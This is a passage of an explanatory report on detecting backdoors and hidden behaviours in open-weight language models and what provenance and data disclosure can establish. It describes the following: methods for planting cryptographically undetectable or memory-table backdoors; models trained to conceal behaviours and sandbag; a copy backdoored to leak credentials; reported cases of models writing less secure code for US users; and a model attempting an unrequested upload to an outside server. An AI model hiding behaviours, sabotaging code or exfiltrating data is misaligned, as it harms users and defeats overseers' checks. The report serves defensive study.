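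The training data helped because it included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit, and a team that found those documents could guess the objective. But the successful teams also had the weights, so the game doesn't show how much the data contributed on its own. It also doesn't show how well a team would do with only the weights, which is what anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

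Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closer to that position in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model without access to the model's training data and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

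| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus automated generation of user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus automated control of how answers begin | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal activity. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, where it may reveal behaviour it has learned to hide as an assistant. Having the model write user messages resembles the first step of Microsoft's scanner and can also expose the condition that triggers a behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. But when the model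 wrote user messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. The agent also identified it in 14 of 16 runs on a second model with the same behaviour but different training.

Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time on these. Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they had to operate a version of text completion themselves, they never used it.

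How a model acquired its behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% after the weaker form of training against confession. The average was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger form, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

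These rates are hard to apply to backdoors. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers, which makes them easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger. But a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do considerably better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops more diffusely.

Auditors can raise false alarms too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models concealed their abilities. The team classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. After it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

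Audit results may also depend on how realistic the test models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of realism correlate with how easily auditors can find a planted behaviour, but doesn't establish that realism is the cause.

### Test models and released models

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, also from 2025, has about a trillion. Detection research mostly uses much smaller models.

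| Work | Size of test models (parameters) | R1 compared with the largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khilar's weight statistic | About 360 million | 1,900 times as large |
| TrojAI | Mostly up to 7 billion | 96 times |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | 7 to 9 billion | 75 times |
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion | 48 times |
| BAIT, the scanner that searches for a backdoor's output | Up to 70 billion, not counting closed models | 10 times |
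| AuditBench | 14 and 70 billion | 10 times |

Model size affects some detection methods more than others. TrojAI's weight analysis got worse as models grew, but BAIT still worked well on models with 70 billion parameters. Microsoft's scanner showed no decline across the sizes tested, and it caught all three of the backdoored 14-billion-parameter models. This is encouraging, but it would be a guess to assume the scanner works as well on a model 48 times as large.

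Very large models also differ in design. R1 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of many specialised blocks of weights. A trigger might activate blocks that ordinary prompts seldom use. Microsoft tested no backdoored models with this design, so its results can't show whether the attention and entropy signals would look the same in mixture-of-experts models.

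The gap persists partly because researchers need models with known backdoors to measure detection, and planting a backdoor in a model the size of R1 is expensive. Reese and colleagues report that building good test models became harder as the programme moved to language models. They list larger models, advanced reasoning models and agents among the areas TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. False alarms would be cheaper to study, since researchers could scan existing releases. But nobody can be certain those releases are clean, so someone would have to investigate every alarm.

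### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners and larger tests might close these gaps, but cryptography sets a limit on what any scanner can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the authors prove that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

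$$
\big|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon,
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. "Reasonable" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing. What this implies for an auditor depends on whether $D$ can only send inputs to the model or can also read its weights.

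For an auditor who can only send inputs, the paper gives a construction that works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which a person creates with a secret key and anyone can verify with a public one. The attacker adds the verification procedure to the model and treats part of each input $m$ as a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$
\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
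$$

Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

An auditor with the weights might notice the verification procedure, because the construction doesn't hide it. But the auditor couldn't produce a working trigger, and seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help them make new ones. A scanner that has to produce a working trigger before it flags a model, as Microsoft's does, would therefore pass this one as clean.

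Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. That would protect a backdoor from removal, but a user who tried to fine-tune the model would notice that the training had no effect.

Their stronger result holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. It covers a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains:

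$$
h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).
$$

Only the output weights $w_i$ come from training. The attacker replaces the random $g_i$ with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, reversing its sign and therefore the answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, even for quantum computers. A second version, for a network with a different kind of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster of connections in a random graph.

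Language models differ from this network because developers train all their layers at length. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers could survive such training. The signature construction extends more naturally to language models, since a signature can be a string of characters in a prompt, but the backdoor isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who reads the weights. The paper shows that a clean scan can't rule out every backdoor in principle, but it doesn't prove that an open-weight language model can contain one that no auditor could detect.

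An attacker who can only plant text has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor that reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark whether each one contains the trigger. If $S$ is the attacker's set of examples and $B$ checks whether the backdoor fires, then

$$
h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)
$$

is itself a program that has learned to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good program. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is too hard for the attacker's model as well.

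Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples, but both stayed at chance level when the rule was based on a hard lattice problem.

This proof rules out cryptographic protection for backdoors planted only by poisoning labels. It doesn't make them easy to find, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, which someone scanning a newly released model doesn't have. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, so it gives no assurance about the original developer or anyone who redistributes a modified copy.

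## What can provenance and data disclosure establish that scans cannot?

Provenance is the evidence of where a model file and its training data came from and who changed them. It can expose a tampered model without a search for a trigger, whereas a scanner has to find a backdoor before it can report one. If a downloaded file differs from the developer's original by a single byte, something changed it, even if nobody can work out what the change does.

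### Altered copies

In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, ProjectDiscovery describes a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it backdoored to hand over project credentials. The backdoor worked on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger, and the model responded correctly to all 50 that didn't. The whole project cost less than $50.

Fifty prompts of each kind are enough to show that the backdoor is strong but not that it is well hidden. At 95% confidence, the attack success rate is at least 94%, but the false trigger rate could be as high as 6%.

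ProjectDiscovery also backdoored a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 15 poisoned examples among 1,500, the attack succeeded 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the random seed. The larger model needed 125 poisoned examples among 625. The company considers this consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number needed stays nearly constant across model sizes, but its own number rose more than eightfold. The larger model was given a harder task, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

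Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, used a component that most older models lack. Some new models store part of what they have learned in a very large table. Short sequences of tokens in the prompt determine which entries the model looks up, and the model adds the result to its residual stream. In simplified form,

$$
h'_t=h_t+\alpha_t W e_t ,
$$

where $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, $e_t$ is the retrieved entry and $W$ converts it into a form the model can use. The gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the entry gets through.

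The researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu changed only this memory system. They first tried the attack on a tiny experimental model that chose among five tools. They then tried it on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. HarmBench and AdvBench are public collections of such requests.

| Test | Success rate with the trigger | Without the trigger |
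| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental model, 14.2 million parameters | 96.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 47.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen, HarmBench, a second trigger | 67.0% | 0% |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 64.0% | 0% |

In the experimental model, closing the gates on the trigger cut the success rate to 0.32%, so the backdoor worked through the memory. In Qwen, the attack changed 32.8 million of 176 billion parameters, or 0.019%. The altered model answered 84 of 100 harmless factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

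A comparison with the original file will always reveal such a small change, though a scanner might well miss it. Fogel and colleagues built a program that checks a model against the publisher's signed list of files before loading it. The program accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones. Checking only the memory table would have missed the attack, which changed how the model uses the table's entries but left the entries themselves intact.

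A model's country or company of origin does not protect it from this kind of tampering. AISLE concluded from its five backdoored models that the attack works regardless of architecture or origin. Altered copies are also easy to find. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

### What a signature proves

Signing a model starts with a hash, a number that a public formula calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives a 256-bit number. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The developer lists the hash $h_i$ of every file in a manifest $M$, then signs the manifest with a secret key to get the signature $\sigma$. A user who has the matching public key $pk$ accepts the download only if

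$$
\mathrm{Verify}(pk,M,\sigma)=1\quad\text{and}\quad H(f_i)=h_i\ \text{for every file } f_i .
$$

The first condition shows that the key's owner signed this manifest, and the second shows that the files match it. The check takes minutes and works equally well for any trigger, including the cryptographic ones that no scanner could find.

NVIDIA signs models in this way just before it publishes them in its catalogue. One signature covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizer. This matters because an attacker can tamper with the template that formats conversations for the model without changing the weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes testing this attack on eighteen models.

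*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, presents signing as a basis for trust between model producers and users. Anyone can create a key, call themselves Alibaba and sign a backdoored copy of Qwen, so the user must get the real public key from a source the attacker doesn't control. The producer must also protect its secret key, because anyone who steals it can sign any model in the producer's name.

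The signature also covers only the exact files the developer signed. A volunteer who quantises a model changes nearly every byte, so the signature doesn't cover the quantised version. The user then has to trust the volunteer or quantise the signed original themselves.

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026 for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the guidance advises companies to establish provenance before they test behaviour, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Companies should record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. After deployment, they should watch for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it and newly reported vulnerabilities. They should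 also keep controls that they can update quickly, such as input filters, access restrictions and human oversight.

The order makes sense because test results mean little if the company later deploys a different file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduced its trigger scanner, likewise treats scanning as one part of ensuring end-to-end integrity. But a signature establishes only the last step of a model's history. A developer that trained on poisoned text or planted a backdoor will sign the model like any other release, and the signature will be valid.

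NVIDIA followed the guidance in December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing a model's risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes evaluations and further training, which can improve a model's behaviour but provide no information about its training data.

A signature may not even reveal which other models a developer used to build a release. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that a developer can start from another company's weights, train on another model's answers or reuse its tokenizer. For example, NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen weights, according to its documentation. Choosing one of these models would not help a buyer avoid Chinese training data.

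Cisco also released a tool that compares two models to see whether one derives from the other. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), the tool compares the models' configurations before loading any weights. Such a tool can help when a model has no documentation. It can also help identify related models that may have inherited a backdoor found in one model.

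### How much disclosure is enough?

Outsiders can find traces of a model's training data even if the developer doesn't publish it. Waight and colleagues did this by getting commercial models to complete phrases from Chinese state media. But these tests can show only that some text was probably in the training data. A model that fails to complete a phrase may still have seen the text without memorising it, so outsiders can't rule out poisoned data or learn what the developer filtered out.

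The EU AI Act requires somewhat more. Every provider, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of older models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

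Under the Commission's template, providers report the approximate amount of data, the names of large public datasets, and general descriptions of licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data. For text they collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by volume of content, though small companies can list fewer. They also describe how they removed illegal content. They do not have to disclose individual documents or exact proportions.

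The developers of Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 have published such summaries, but both projects are unusually open and would have disclosed much of this information anyway. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence about commercial developers.

The summary would be most useful for finding large sources. The Pravda network has 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites, or about 24,000 per site. Most websites are much smaller, so if a model was trained on the network, the summary's list of sites would probably include some of the network's. A reader could also see whether a developer relied heavily on a particular government's news sites. But the list would miss most copies of state-coordinated text, which Waight and colleagues found mainly on other sites.

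The summary would almost never reveal a small attack. An attacker could spread 250 poisoned documents across websites too small to appear in it, or put them on a large, reputable site. Political filtering could also go unnoticed, because a domain could be missing for other reasons, such as blocking crawlers or being too small to list. The template also covers post-training data, but a developer could list examples that teach refusals under a heading as general as "synthetic data".

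Outsiders can check much more when a developer releases the full corpus. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, and a tool that finds passages of the training text matching a model's answer. With a public corpus, an outsider can measure how much state media text it contains, as Waight's team did with CulturaX, or compare it before and after filtering. If the post-training data is also public, the outsider can read the examples that taught the model to refuse. Rager and colleagues used such data from Tulu-3, another Allen Institute model, to check their crawler's results.

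Finding an unknown trigger is still hard. OLMo 3's main pretraining mixture has nearly 6 trillion tokens. If it contained 250 documents like those in Souly et al., they would make up about one token in 14 million. A search for phrases that recur in a few hundred documents would return vast numbers of slogans, product names and copyright notices. An attacker could also evade the search by not repeating any phrase.

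The corpus becomes much more useful once an auditor has a suspicion. If a scanner returns a strange phrase, the auditor can look up every document that contains it. The phrase might come from a website's repeated footer, or from hundreds of pages that pair it with the same malicious instruction. Pages of the second kind could be evidence of intent, which the weights alone can't provide. The auditor could also train two small models, one with the suspicious documents and one without, to see whether those documents cause the suspected behaviour.

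### Could a developer prove what it trained on?

A developer could also release a clean corpus and train on something else. The simplest safeguard is a signed record that links the hashes of the data, code and final weights. The record takes almost no effort to make, and if the data later becomes available, anyone can check whether it matches. But a dishonest developer could sign a false record from the start.

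In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer give a verifier a full transcript of the training run, including the data in order, the code and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals between saved copies and checks that the results match.

If the verifier repeats a randomly chosen share $r$ of the intervals and hidden training took place in $m$ of them, the chance of catching it is about

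$$
1-(1-r)^m .
$$

With $r$ at 5%, the verifier would catch hidden text spread over 60 intervals about 95% of the time, but text confined to one interval only 5% of the time. This weakness matters because Souly's Pythia models learned a backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches, which would easily fit in one interval. The verifier also has to accept small mismatches, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and a small amount of poisoned data might go undetected within that tolerance. Other checks on the transcript could raise the chance of detection.

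The computing cost is not prohibitive. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the basis of R1, took 2.788 million GPU hours, which it priced at about $5.6 million. Repeating 5% of that training would cost about $280,000. Secrecy is probably the greater obstacle, because the verifier needs data and intermediate weights that most developers refuse to publish. The method would therefore require an outside organisation that the developer trusts to keep this material confidential and the public trusts to report honestly.

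Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but they are far too slow for a model the size of R1. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that it took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and R1 has about 67,000 times as many.

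Even a perfect proof would show only that the listed data produced the model. Someone would still need access to that data to check it for poison. A proof that keeps the data secret therefore protects the developer more than the buyer, unless the developer also proves something specific about the data, such as that it excludes a particular source.

### What R1 1776 fixes

A buyer worried about censorship might choose a model that a third party has retrained. The best-known example is R1 1776, a retrained version of the full-size R1 that Perplexity released in February 2025. The company said human experts had identified about 300 topics censored in China. It then built a classifier to find user questions on those topics, collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages, and fine-tuned R1 on factual answers with written reasoning.

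Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human annotators and language models as judges. It reported that the model answered them without censorship and did about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning. It did not report whether a political cue changes the security of the code the model writes, which is the possible side effect that matters most to a programmer. The tests also did not cover quantised copies, and Rager and colleagues later saw refusals return in one of the smaller versions.

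Retraining on 300 topics also leaves the rest of R1 largely as DeepSeek made it. The new answers can supply facts about those topics but can't restore all the text that a state or developer removed from the corpus. If R1 contained a backdoor with an unrelated trigger, there is no particular reason to expect this training to remove it.

A buyer of R1 1776 must trust Perplexity as well as DeepSeek. Perplexity chose the topics, decided which answers counted as factual and defined what its judges should treat as censorship. It published the weights but not the 40,000 examples, so outsiders can't check whether it replaced one slant with another. The model is a reasonable choice for someone who wants answers about Tiananmen Square, but its provenance is harder to establish than that of DeepSeek's original.

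### Has anyone confirmed a backdoor in an original release?

A limited search on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a major developer's original release. A few developers, including Inria (in Gaperon) and the Apertus team, have put harmless triggers in their own models for research and disclosed them. The other public evidence, including CrowdStrike's study of R1, shows suspicious behaviour but does not prove intent.

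In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote code with more flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government. In one test, Qwen3-Coder's code for an administrator's console had about 130% more vulnerabilities for a US agency than for a generic user, while Claude's code became more secure.

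The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five, so Chinese training alone doesn't explain the flaws. Longer programs also tend to contain more flaws, and a model might write longer programs for a government agency. Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from one experiment and doesn't claim to have shown backdoors or deliberate insertion of flaws.

The security company Hirundo later found a similar pattern in Qwen3-Coder. According to iXBT's *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), 70% of the applications the model wrote for an American defence contractor were vulnerable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, gives the same gap in relative terms, with the American contractor's code 19% more likely to be hackable.

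Whether an 11-point gap could be chance depends on the number of applications. With 100 for each customer, $p$ would be about 0.10, and with 300 it would be below 0.01. Like CrowdStrike's Tibet result, this behavior would make a poor backdoor, because the false trigger rate would be 59%. Hirundo removed the gap by adjusting the model, but that doesn't reveal the cause, because further training can weaken both planted backdoors and accidental associations.

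These two results are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because different companies found that Qwen3-Coder did worse for American government or defence users. They don't establish what causes the difference. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, so an independent replication with published prompts and code would be valuable.

In late October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, the file contained only placeholder text and the test environment blocked the upload. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use external tools.

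Outside researchers suggested a more ordinary explanation. Alibaba probably trained the model on many practice tasks, and if these routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model would learn to do the same. They also objected that Cohere had tested the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete, which steers it towards such behaviour and doesn't measure how often it occurs unprompted. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but its co-founder Ivan Zhang also said it was hard to assign intention.

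The practice tasks could help settle whether the behaviour was accidental. If hundreds of them ended with an upload to the same servers, the accidental explanation would be very convincing. Without access to the tasks, Alibaba's critics and defenders are arguing over behaviour that fits both accounts. A week earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but that order doesn't prove there is a backdoor either.

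### What each kind of evidence can rule out

Buyers can also test a model on their own work, with their own documents, tools and permissions. If $n$ independent, representative tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or about 0.3% for a thousand tests. Such results are useful evidence about accidental failures in everyday work, but they provide little evidence about a trigger that appears once in a million prompts.

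Limits on what a model can do are useful even when nobody knows why it misbehaves. The sandbox blocked Qwen's upload without anyone having to determine whether it was sabotage or an unintended result of training. A block on unapproved network connections could also have stopped ProjectDiscovery's model from sending out credentials.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
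| Valid signature from the developer | Changes to the signed files after signing, if the key is genuine and secure | Poisoned data, censorship and backdoors from before signing |
| Lineage comparison | Some false claims about which model a release came from | Whether the parent or the changes are harmful |
| Clean scan for triggers | Most backdoors of the kinds on which the scanner has proved reliable | Unfamiliar, unreliable or cryptographic triggers |
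| EU data summary | Heavy reliance on unlisted large websites or datasets, if the summary is accurate | Small attacks, most political filtering and copied propaganda |
| Full training corpus | A particular known text or source, if the developer really used this corpus | Triggers that nobody knows to look for |
| Proof of training data | Large differences between the declared and actual data | Poison in the declared data, and small additions that the checks miss |
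| Uncensored derivative with published tests | Frequent refusals on the tested topics, in the tested version | Other topics, side effects, old backdoors and the new developer's slant |
| Tests in the user's own setting | Frequent failures on the user's normal tasks | Rare triggers and conditions that the tests didn't include |
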